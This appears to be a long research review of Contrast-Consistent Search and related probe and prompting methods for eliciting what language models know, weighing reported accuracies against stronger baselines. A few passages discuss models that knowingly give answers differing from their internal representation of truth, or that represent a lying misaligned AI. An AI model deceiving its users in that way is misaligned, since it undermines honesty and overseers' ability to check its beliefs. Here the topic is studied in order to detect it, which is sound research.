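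A result in one of the paper's footnotes weakens the test further. When Burns and colleagues replaced the wrong answers in the list with correct ones, the models behaved much the same. If true and false examples have the same effect, accuracy cannot be falling because the examples are false. Burns and colleagues suggest that the prefix may make the input unlike anything the model saw in training.

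Burns and colleagues also looked at which words UnifiedQA tended to produce for film reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" were the most likely. With it, both words lost probability to irrelevant ones, including many numbers, apparently because several answers in the prefix were numbers. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. That seems right, but it was imitating the kind of answer, such as a number, which is different from calling a good review bad. The test shows that an encoder probe can keep working when an odd context disrupts the output, but not that UnifiedQA represented the truth internally and output a falsehood instead. Researchers have since tested that more directly by training models to answer falsely.

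### Does the probe only copy the answer?

Burns and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence, besides the prefix result, that CCS does more than recover what the model was about to say, which prompting already provides. On T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better on activations from the middle of the network than on those from the end, where a copy of the answer should be easiest to find.

The researchers also tested DeBERTa without its extra training on sentence pairs, when it can only fill in hidden words. They gave it product reviews with no word hidden, each introduced by a sentence that called the review positive or negative, and took the activation of the last token. Because the proposed answer came before the review, there was no obvious reason for the output at the last token to relate to it. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy. An improvised form of prompting, based on how strongly the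 output at the last token favoured "positive" over "negative", reached 71.6%.

This is good evidence that CCS does not depend on an informative output at the same position, but it is a weak comparison with prompting. The natural way to prompt a model of this kind is to hide the word "positive" or "negative" and see which one it fills in. Burns and colleagues report no such test, so the 22-point gap is between CCS and a method that people would be unlikely to choose.

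Burns and colleagues tested each CCS probe on all the datasets it wasn't trained on, including ones with different answer words. In most cases it did about as well as a probe trained on the test dataset itself. Probes trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% on transfer, 0.6 points more than the figure without transfer. This suggests that CCS finds something common to the tasks, rather than a quirk of each dataset. But the probes had two kinds of help. Burns and colleagues centred the activations separately for each dataset, which requires a batch of unlabelled questions from the new task. They also chose the sign separately for each test set, so a direction that meant "true" on one dataset and "false" on another would count as a successful transfer.

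Training one probe on several datasets at once gives stronger support, because a single direction then has to work for all of them. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger did this for UnifiedQA and GPT-J and found that the shared probe did not perform significantly worse than a separate probe for each dataset. Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so the result covers tasks that the models handled well.

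None of these tests compares the probe with prompting question by question, so they leave the recovery claim open.

### What the prompting side lacked

Burns and colleagues report no few-shot baseline in the main text or the appendices. The misleading prefix is closest in form, but its questions are unrelated to the task, and the paper gives no accuracies for the version with correct answers. They also did not have the models reason before answering or check their own answers, and they did not combine answers across wordings. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* proposes a simpler addition, an opening line that describes the model as an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly, and recommends it for both prompting and CCS, since it might help either.

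Burns and colleagues knew that better ways of prompting existed, including some that exploit consistency between answers without using labels. They set these aside because such methods still start from the model's outputs. They also say that beating prompting was not their main goal. Still, the four-point lead is only over the two most basic prompting methods. The first attempts at a broader comparison came soon afterwards. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, studied how example questions in the context affect CCS, and added baselines that take the model's prediction from an earlier layer without training a probe.

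## How much of the probe's accuracy comes from the method itself?

Before CCS training starts, the researcher writes the contrast pairs, chooses which token to read and centres the activations. After training, the researcher picks whichever sign gives the higher accuracy. The 2022 experiments did not measure how accurate an untrained probe would be with the same steps. Several researchers ran that control and others in 2023, and found that CCS usually beats an untrained probe but that simpler methods do about as well as CCS on the same contrast pairs.

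### An untrained probe as the floor

Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* measured the accuracy of probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J that were initialized randomly, as in CCS, but never trained. These random probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Roger concluded that CCS beats random probes, though not by a huge margin. The CCS team replied in a comment on the post that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. Both descriptions are fair, but 95% is much less impressive against a baseline of 75% than against one of 50%.

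The sign choice explains only a little of the 75%. Suppose a probe's answers were independent coin flips. Its accuracy $a$ on $n$ test questions would usually miss 50% by a small amount, in either direction, and the sign choice would turn every shortfall into an equal excess. The expected accuracy is then

$$E[\max(a,\, 1-a)] \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

With 400 test questions, choosing the better sign would raise the average accuracy of random guessing to 52%. The other 23 points must come from how the activations are arranged. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, so without the sign choice, random probes would average exactly 50% on any data. Since they average 75% with it, their original accuracies must be 25 points above or below 50% on average. This requires most questions with the answer "Yes" to lie on one side of an arbitrary direction and most with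 the answer "No" to lie on the other.

A simple model gives a sense of how prominent the right answer must be for this to happen. Suppose that the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair is a fixed vector, which points one way if the answer is "Yes" and the opposite way if it is "No", plus random variation spread evenly over many directions. Let $r^2$ be the squared length of the fixed vector divided by the total variance of the rest. After the sign choice, the expected accuracy of a random probe on a large test set is

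$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to $r = 1$, so the right answer accounts for half of the variation in the differences. For 60%, it needs to account for only about a tenth. These figures are rough because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but they show why a high score for random probes is itself a finding about the model. In the comments, the CCS team similarly called such scores additional evidence that accurate directions can be quite prominent.

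They also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Roger used only datasets that the models handled well, which favours cases where the right answer is prominent. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, did not select datasets in this way. They tested three models on five datasets, with 400 test questions each. For UnifiedQA, they used a smaller version than Roger did and took activations from both the encoder and the decoder. The table gives the average accuracies in percent.

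| Activations | Random probe | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 86.7 |

Random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy, well below 75% but well above the 52% that the sign choice alone would give. CCS averaged 7 points more, so random probes account for about two-thirds of its accuracy above 50%.

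The averages include some outright failures by CCS, which scored below the random probes in 8 of the 20 combinations of activations and dataset. In three of these eight, the supervised probe did not do well either, so there may have been little for CCS to find. In the other five, the supervised probe scored above 80%, so the activations contained the answer, but CCS training produced a less accurate probe than random choice of a probe did on average. On news topics with DeBERTa, for example, CCS scored 50%, random probes averaged 65% and the supervised probe reached 94%.

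### Other ways of searching the same pairs

The PCA probe and bimodal salience search use the same contrast pairs as CCS but not its loss. In the current version of their 2022 paper, Burns and colleagues report average accuracies of 71.2% for CCS, 70.1% for the PCA probe and 70.2% for bimodal search. Emmons pointed to this comparison and argued that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs rather than the CCS loss.

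Using an earlier version of the paper, Emmons estimated that the simpler methods reach roughly 97–98% of CCS's accuracy. The current figures give 98–99%. These ratios make the simpler methods look better than they are, because even random guessing would reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. A better comparison counts only the points above 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. The PCA probe gains 20.1 such points to CCS's 21.2, or about 95%, which still supports Emmons.

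The PCA probe led calibrated prompting by 2.9 points, so only about one point of CCS's four-point lead depends on the CCS loss. Methods without that loss also beat prompting on UnifiedQA with the misleading prefix, where prompting scored 70.9%. Bimodal search scored 83.4%, almost the same as the 83.8% for CCS, and the PCA probe scored 76.7%.

CCS's one-point advantage varies by model. It was about 3 points more accurate than the PCA probe on T5 and UnifiedQA, but almost 4 points less accurate on RoBERTa. Fry and colleagues found larger differences. In their experiments, the PCA probe was nearly 9 points more accurate on DeBERTa, CCS was nearly 8 points more accurate on UnifiedQA's decoder, and the PCA probe was 2 points more accurate overall. Neither method is reliably better, and an auditor without labels would have no obvious way to tell which to trust on a new model.

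These comparisons change the search but keep the contrast pairs fixed, so they show directly that the choice of search matters little on average. They don't directly show that the accuracy comes from the pairs, but that is a plausible inference, since subtracting one half of a pair from the other removes most of what is unrelated to the answer. Fry and colleagues reach the same conclusion after comparing several loss functions of their own. They also point out that CCS's answer depends only on the difference between the two halves, so true and false texts need not form separate clusters.

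### What the consistency requirement changes

One of the losses that Fry and colleagues designed makes it possible to see what CCS is doing differently from PCA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" halves along a direction, after centring. The loss combines the average squared difference between the halves with the average squared sum, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1:

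$$L = (\lambda - 1)\, E\left[(X - Y)^2\right] + \lambda\, E\left[(X + Y)^2\right]$$

A pair at +1 and −1 has a squared difference of 4 and a squared sum of 0, while a pair at +1 and +1 has a squared difference of 0 and a squared sum of 4. If $\lambda$ is 0, minimising the loss spreads the halves as far apart as possible, which gives the PCA probe. If $\lambda$ is close to 1, minimising the loss mainly makes the halves cancel out, which is very nearly the effect of the consistency term in CCS.

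Fry and colleagues found that the value of $\lambda$ that best imitated CCS was always at least 0.9. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With $\lambda$ set to imitate CCS, the new probes had an average similarity of 0.63 to CCS probes. Separate runs of CCS had an average similarity of 0.78 to one another, while PCA probes had a similarity of only 0.17 to CCS.

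The consistency requirement therefore influences which direction CCS finds, but it does not reliably make the probe more accurate. When Fry and colleagues instead chose $\lambda$ to maximize accuracy, average accuracy rose to 75.6%, and the best value was often close to 0, where the method is nearly the same as PCA. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset using the training labels, so the 4.5-point gain over CCS does not come from a fair comparison between unsupervised methods. Much of the gain may come from using labels to switch between a probe like CCS and one like PCA.

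Schouten and Bloem later found that probes trained on the confidence term alone did almost as well as full CCS, which supports the same conclusion.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. In every case tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons and as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect.

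That conclusion may be right, but the agreement test is weak evidence for it. The test shows only that the methods agree more often than they would if they were independent, and two quite different methods could do so just because both tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Farquhar and colleagues also describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely, but maximising the variance rewards consistency too. Agreement with PCA therefore shows that researchers can do without the CCS loss, but it doesn't show that consistency plays no part in the result.

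Their results on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, are more useful here. On activations from one of its middle layers, PCA and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, performed well and varied less between random starting points than CCS did. The simpler methods are thus not just a substitute for CCS on the smaller models of 2022. (The experiments in which Farquhar and colleagues planted distracting features concern a different matter, namely whether any of these methods finds truth.)

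### Many directions, similar answers

CCS and PCA can find very different directions and still give nearly the same answers. On film reviews with DeBERTa, Fry and colleagues report accuracies of 95.5% for CCS and 95.0% for the PCA probe, although their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.06. Even if the two probes never made the same mistake, they would agree on 90.5% of the reviews.

Roger found the same thing within CCS itself by training up to 20 CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA. For a UnifiedQA probe trained on all the datasets together, removing the original direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Yet repeated runs of ordinary CCS on one dataset found roughly the same direction each time, at least where accuracy was high. The loss therefore favors a particular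 direction, but many others are almost as accurate.

Roger described the 20 probes as using completely different information and concluded that the model has many truth-like features. The comments under the post give good reason to doubt this. In an example Roger gave there, every true text has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each number then classifies every text perfectly, and the corresponding directions are all at right angles to each other, but they all carry the same information. Alex Mennen, a commenter, gave a similar example with a little independent noise added to each number.

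The CCS team said that they had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that they cared about whether the directions gave different answers. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many different boundaries will separate them. Comparing the 20 probes' answers question by question would help show whether they differ. Another commenter suggested combining the probes. Roger doubted that this would raise accuracy much, but someone replied that averaging often helps on new questions because it cancels uncorrelated errors. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

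Roger also removed the mean difference from the activations. This direction requires labels to compute, because it is the average activation of the true texts minus that of the false ones. After the removal, the accuracy of both CCS and the supervised probe fell to about 50%. Roger concluded that a single direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS fails to find it.

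One commenter objected that this might be a fact about linear algebra rather than about language models. The commenter generated artificial data in which two numbers each helped predict the label. After removing the mean difference, no linear classifier worked well on these data either. This is often to be expected, because removing the mean difference gives both groups the same average, and a linear classifier usually relies on a difference between averages.

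Roger agreed that nothing in the result is specific to neural networks but replied that the result does not hold for all data, because outliers can shift an average without affecting most of the points. For example, suppose true texts are at 1, 1, 1 and −3, and false texts are at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, but a boundary at zero still classifies six of the eight correctly. The result therefore gives some information about how the activations are distributed, though less than it first seems to.

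Finding usable information after removing the CCS direction tells us little about the accuracy of CCS because, as Mennen pointed out, CCS does not try to remove information. A probe that reads one number can have as low a loss as a probe that averages two, even if removing the first probe's direction leaves the second number intact. Supervised probes also leave usable information behind. Deleting the CCS direction is therefore a poor way to test how a model behaves without its representation of truth.

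### What training still adds

Roger's overfitted probes were mostly right on new questions even when their CCS loss was worse than that of a constant score, which suggests that the accuracy does not come from satisfying the loss. The well-separated scores shown in the 2022 paper came from training questions, and the CCS team acknowledged that they had forgotten to say so. They did not think the distinction between training and new questions mattered much for an unsupervised method, since a user can include the questions of interest in the training set.

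Fry and colleagues found that, on general yes-or-no questions, the CCS probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident scores but was right only 52% of the time. The probe on the decoder gave scores clustered around 0.5 and was right 98% of the time. They suggest no longer describing the scores as probabilities. An auditor without labels also can't assume that a confident probe is accurate.

Accuracy also depends on the format of the text. Roger added distracting endings, which hurt CCS on GPT-J's last layer but had no effect on UnifiedQA. Adding only a full stop did no harm on GPT-J. So placing the answer at the very end of the text is another part of the preparation that helps CCS on some models.

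Still, Roger found that CCS was more accurate on both models than one would expect from choosing a good direction by chance. A single CCS probe can also work for several tasks, as the 92% on UnifiedQA shows. But there is little evidence that the consistency loss is responsible for these results, since other searches over the same contrast pairs usually find directions that are about as accurate.

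## How do later probes compare with better prompts?

After 2022, researchers tested probes on newer models and compared them with better prompts. Probes still beat weak prompts by wide margins, but better prompts often remove much of that lead. In a 2025 comparison, a prompting-based method that was given no correct answers beat CCS by 10 to 28 percentage points.

### A probe that starts with a question

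In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied a PCA probe to Llama 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Unlike users of CCS, they asked the model about truth before reading its activations. Each prompt begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and a proposed answer, and stops after "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The probe reads the activation of the last token, from which the model would otherwise predict its verdict.

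Zou and colleagues fitted the probe to the differences between randomly paired texts instead of using contrast pairs. Random pairs can work because many combine a right answer with a wrong one. They used labels only to choose the layer and sign.

The table compares these results with those of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM). In ICM, a model labels a set of questions through prompting and then trains on its own labels. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The GSM8K task is to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and the Alpaca task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The other datasets cover science, common sense and reading comprehension.

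Scores are accuracies in percent, and the 2025 zero-shot scores are approximate. The 2023 rows average the three model sizes. They are of historical interest, since Llama 2 is far weaker than current models.

| Source | Model | Data | Probe | Labels used | Prompting baseline | Prompt score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 Chat | TruthfulQA | PCA | Layer, sign | Zero-shot, most probable answer | 32.3 | 60.7 |
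| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 Chat | TruthfulQA | PCA | Layer, sign | Zero-shot, rated truthfulness | 47.2 | 60.7 |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 | OpenbookQA | PCA | Layer, sign; prompt's examples | Few-shot | 48.4 | 59.2 |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 | CommonsenseQA | PCA | Layer, sign; prompt's examples | Few-shot | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 | ARC-Easy | PCA | Layer, sign; prompt's examples | Few-shot | 84.6 | 86.4 |
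| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 | ARC-Challenge | PCA | Layer, sign; prompt's examples | Few-shot | 59.9 | 65.7 |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 | RACE | PCA | Layer, sign; prompt's examples | Few-shot | 49.5 | 60.3 |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | CCS | Layer, sign | Zero-shot | 48 | 67.0 |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | CCS | Layer, sign | ICM, then fine-tuning | 77.0 | 67.0 |
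| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA | CCS | Layer, sign | Zero-shot | 60 | 63.0 |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA | CCS | Layer, sign | ICM, then fine-tuning | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | Alpaca | CCS | Layer, sign | Zero-shot | 50 | 53.0 |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | Alpaca | CCS | Layer, sign | ICM, then fine-tuning | 68.0 | 53.0 |

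The two sets of TruthfulQA scores are not comparable. The 2023 task was to pick one answer from several, so random guessing would score below 50%. The 2025 task was to judge each answer true or false.

### How much of the lead comes from a poor question?

The standard way to score TruthfulQA takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as text, rather than asking which answer is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows that probability and truth can differ. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Across a set of negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was −0.89.

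Zou and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks the model to rate each answer's truthfulness using seven set expressions. The score is the average of the expressions' values, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This raised mean accuracy from 32.3% to 47.2%, closing just over half of the gap to the probe. On the largest model it closed almost three-quarters of the gap, but on the smallest it raised accuracy by only about one point, to 26 points below the probe.

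Zou and colleagues attribute the low standard accuracy largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that differ from its internal concept of truth. For the larger models, a simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the standard method did not involve asking the model for the truth. For the smallest model, it seems more likely that the probe recovers knowledge the prompts miss. But that model may just be bad at using a seven-step scale, and both prompts were zero-shot.

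The probe beat few-shot prompting by an average of 6 points on the five other datasets and scored higher in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The choice of layer can change accuracy by more than that. For the 13-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, the probe scored 54.2% on the layer selected using six example questions and 64.2% on the layer with the best test accuracy.

The layout of the question can matter even more. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) compares scoring each option separately with showing the model all the options at once. On ARC-Challenge, showing all the options raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 64% to 93%. Zou and colleagues probably scored the options separately in their few-shot baseline, because the Llama developers appear to have switched to showing them together only with Llama 3. Llama 2 might have gained less, but because the gain could be this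 large, the probe's 6-point lead is weak evidence that the model has knowledge missing from its answers. The probe was also given only one answer at a time, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but someone questioning the model in practice could show it every option.

Better prompting can also help the probe. On DeBERTa, the method of Zou and colleagues averaged 82% on six datasets where CCS had averaged 69% in the 2022 experiments. Their use of PCA may account for part of the difference, since Fry and colleagues also found PCA more accurate than CCS on this model. But Zou and colleagues also changed the text, and they read the activation at a word, such as "correctness", that named what they were looking for.

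Marks and Tegmark gave prompting more help. They tried different numbers of examples, searched for the prompts with the highest accuracy, and calibrated the answers. They still called the result "a surprisingly weak baseline". This is some of the better evidence for probes from that period, because the statements were very simple and they used labels to help choose the prompt.

Marks and Tegmark trained CCS on pairs of opposite statements, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". On the two larger Llama 2 models, CCS probes trained only on number comparisons judged Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, and so did supervised probes. But the CCS direction had less effect on the model's verdicts. Shifting the 13-billion-parameter model's activations along a supervised direction, from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, moved its verdict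 on false statements 26% of the way towards its verdict on true ones, compared with 8% for the CCS direction.

To find out where CCS adds value, Bashkansky et al. compared it with predictions decoded from earlier layers, as Halawi and colleagues had done. If an earlier layer's prediction is as accurate as CCS, the benefit comes from reading earlier in the network, not from searching for a direction. Bashkansky et al. also used statements joined by "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised, an idea Burns and colleagues had proposed but not tried.

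### Prompts that improve without correct answers

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured how much prompting can improve accuracy without any correct answers. They put randomly labelled example questions before the real one. With four such examples, accuracy was about 10 points higher than zero-shot on GSM8K and about 13 points higher on TruthfulQA. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples most likely help by showing the model what the task is and what form the answer should take.

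Correct labels can still improve accuracy more than random labels. On GSM8K, accuracy did not exceed about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with 16 correctly labeled examples.

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting closes most of that gap. Shrivastava and colleagues used the model's zero-shot predictions as the answers in eight-example prompts, then used the resulting predictions in 128-example prompts. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of prompting with correct labels, while on GSM8K accuracy improved substantially only after the second round. Further rounds or examples added at most a point or two. On Alpaca, bootstrapping could add little because a single randomly labelled example already brought accuracy within a point of that achieved with correct labels.

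Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the prompts in the ICM experiments ended with a stray space, which had lowered some of the prompting scores. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so after a stray space the model tends to predict a number. It completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt ended with an extra space, it continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and few-shot accuracy with random labels by more. The zero-shot scores in the 2025 rows of the table are therefore probably somewhat too low.

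### Internal coherence maximisation, step by step

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short account of the same work, describe ICM as a search for labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable. Labels are mutually predictable if the model, shown all the others, finds each one probable. For a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ICM tries to maximise

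$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

Here $D_{-i}$ is the set without question $i$, $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ is a weight that starts at 50. For mathematics problems, labels contradict each other when they mark two different answers to the same problem as correct.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set up gradually:

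1. It gives random labels to a few questions, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It draws another question, with a strong preference for one that has a logical link to a question already in the set.
3. It puts the other labelled questions in the prompt and takes the label the model finds more probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the best.
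5. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, and then returns to step 2.

The number $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The search can therefore recover from early mistakes and later stabilize.

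The separate repair step is necessary because the score penalizes contradictions only lightly. Raising the model's probability for one label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 50 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 29, to $U$. A contradictory pair subtracts only 2, since the count includes it in both orders.

ICM also avoids the sign choice that CCS leaves open. For example, consistency requires opposite labels for "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty", but it doesn't determine which claim gets "True". ICM resolves this because the model already associates the word "True" with claims it treats as correct.

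Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels were almost as accurate as models fine-tuned on correct labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% on GSM8K and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from individual human annotators. The errors in ICM's labels also seem to matter less than random errors would. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were as accurate as ICM's, and prompting with these labels gave substantially worse results than prompting with ICM's.

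Another task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. People got about 60% right and ICM got 79.7%. This is an example of a model containing information that its questioners lack, and ICM elicited it without using the model's activations. ICM may not have been needed either, since Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% with zero-shot prompting, compared with about 65% in the original experiments.

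### How well does the 2025 result hold up?

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM with its published code and the original settings, and other researchers told them of similar problems. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. Someone running the search would need correct answers to know when accuracy had peaked and stop there.

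The TruthfulQA score may also be too high, because the consistency rule for that dataset used information about which answers to a question have the same correct label. If several answers to one question are all false and the rule forces them to have the same label, identifying one obviously wrong answer is enough to label the others false. The method therefore gets some information from the correct labels, though it is supposed to use none.

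These doubts matter less for prompting in general, because simpler methods did nearly as well. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with contradictions removed almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels, but only for small training sets. With more than ten times as many examples, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 more points, while the simple label-free methods mostly either didn't improve or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that scale.

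Their work also includes a result in favour of probes. A probe inspired by ICM did about as well as CCS on a few datasets and often came very close to a supervised probe. This result calls for some caution because bugs affected some of the other probes in the comparison. It need not conflict with the low CCS scores in the table, where CCS is compared with a retrained model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. The datasets may also differ in difficulty. However, the CCS scores in the table already benefited from using the test labels to choose the best layer and sign.

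All these tests used balanced data in which nothing was more prominent than the right answer. Canavan and colleagues removed these conditions in their 2026 stress tests.

### Equal accuracy is not equal answers

Suppose a probe and a prompt each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

| | Prompt right | Prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 750 | 50 |
| Probe wrong | 50 | 150 |

Both methods score 80%. The 50 questions that only the probe got right might reflect information the model contains but does not output, or they might be noise. Only the prompt got another 50 right, so the probe is right on half of the 100 questions where the two disagree, which is no better than chance.

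A sensible first check is to repeat both measurements with new wordings and a newly trained probe. If the disagreements came from guessing, the probe should be right on only about 25 of the 50 it originally got right. If it is still right on 45, the disagreements have a stable cause. That alone isn't enough, though, because the probe may repeat its mistakes on the other 50 just as consistently.

A rule fixed in advance might be to choose the probe's answer when its score is extreme and the prompt's two probabilities are close. Suppose this rule applies to 40 of 100 new disagreements and the probe is right on 30 of them. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 0.1% of the time, so the probe has added information, even though the rule raises total accuracy only from 80% to 82%. If the probe were right on 24 of the 40, the result could reasonably be due to chance, since guessing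 does at least that well about 13% of the time.

Even a successful rule shows only that the probe beats this prompt. The next step is to ask the model about the same items again with a stronger procedure, such as bootstrapped few-shot prompting or reasoning before the answer. If that procedure gets most of them right without introducing as many new errors on other items, the problem was the first prompt. A second prompt with the same accuracy is another useful control, because two prompts will also disagree on some questions. If the second prompt corrects as many of the first one's errors as the probe does, reading activations has added nothing beyond what another prompt provides.

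### What a match is worth

The better prompts take much more computation than a probe. Shrivastava and colleagues needed about 40 minutes, or 2.4 seconds each, to label 1,000 examples with prompts of up to 128 examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end graphics processors, and its computation grows with the square of the number of examples because each new label requires processing all the earlier ones again. The probe's advantage shrinks if the model has to be run on extra input for it. CCS has to run the model on both halves of each contrast pair, and the method of Zou and colleagues needs a separate run with its question about truthfulness.

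A probe's accuracy can also change less than a prompt's when the wording changes, depending on which token the probe reads. Zou and colleagues added a remark in which the user suggests an answer and asks what the model thinks. On TruthfulQA with the 13-billion-parameter model, this lowered the accuracy of the rating prompt from 50.3% to 39.5%. A probe at the last token fell similarly, from 49.7% to 37.8%, but a probe within the word "truthfulness" stayed at 50.6%. But on ARC-Challenge with the largest model, probes at two positions within that word lost about 10 and 21 points, compared with 13 for the prompt. An auditor who writes the question can leave the suggestion out, so this stability matters more for monitoring conversations that other people start.

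A probe is a better check on a prompt when their errors overlap less. In the example above, the two methods agree on 900 questions and are right on 750 of them, so agreement raises the chance of a correct answer only from 80% to 83%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 680 questions and be right on 640 of them, or 94%. Disagreement is more useful here, because someone who reviewed only the 100 disputed questions would find a quarter of the prompt's 200 errors by checking a tenth of the questions.

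## Does logical consistency single out truth?

A probe's accuracy shows how often it is right, but not whether it has found the model's knowledge or something else that happens to agree with that knowledge. Burns and colleagues assume that few features besides truth take opposite values in the two halves of a contrast pair, and CCS depends on this assumption to find knowledge. If many features do, CCS could find any of them.

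### A short list of candidates

In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) accepted that some features other than truth would also be logically consistent. A future model trained on human text would probably represent both what a human would say and what the model itself takes to be true. Burns guessed that current models represent only something like what a human would call true.

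The plan was to find the truth-like features that a model represents consistently and then choose among them. Burns expected there to be only a few. A model may find it useful to represent whether people would believe a statement, but rarely whether Bill Gates would, unless the prompt asked about him. After finding one consistent feature, a researcher could search for another that was uncorrelated with it, and then repeat the process. Burns imagined ending up with two to eight candidates but thought that even 1,024 would be manageable, because ten yes-or-no facts can single out one of them.

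These facts would have to come without labels. Burns suggested using questions that no human can answer. On such questions, a feature for what people would say should stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own view should be close to 0% or 100%. A model might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, which would differ from the model's own view exactly where the imagined AI lies. Burns hypothesized that lying has to be deliberate, which would make the lies easier to predict from the representations of the imagined liar. Burns called these ideas a rough sketch, and said the 2022 experiments had not shown that anyone could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say.

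In *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, published the same month, Huben doubted that the list would be short. Language models are good at playing roles, so a capable one might represent hundreds of viewpoints that disagree in overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben also objected that Burns and colleagues had scored CCS against the correct answers, which tests the model's knowledge only if that knowledge matches those answers. The model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the other viewpoints, but Huben wanted an experiment showing this.

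### Any yes-or-no property has zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Take any such property $h$, for example whether the question mentions an animal, and let $h$ be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for those that don't. Now consider a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score $h$ and the "No" text the score $1 - h$:

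$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h + (1 - (1 - h))\right] = h$$

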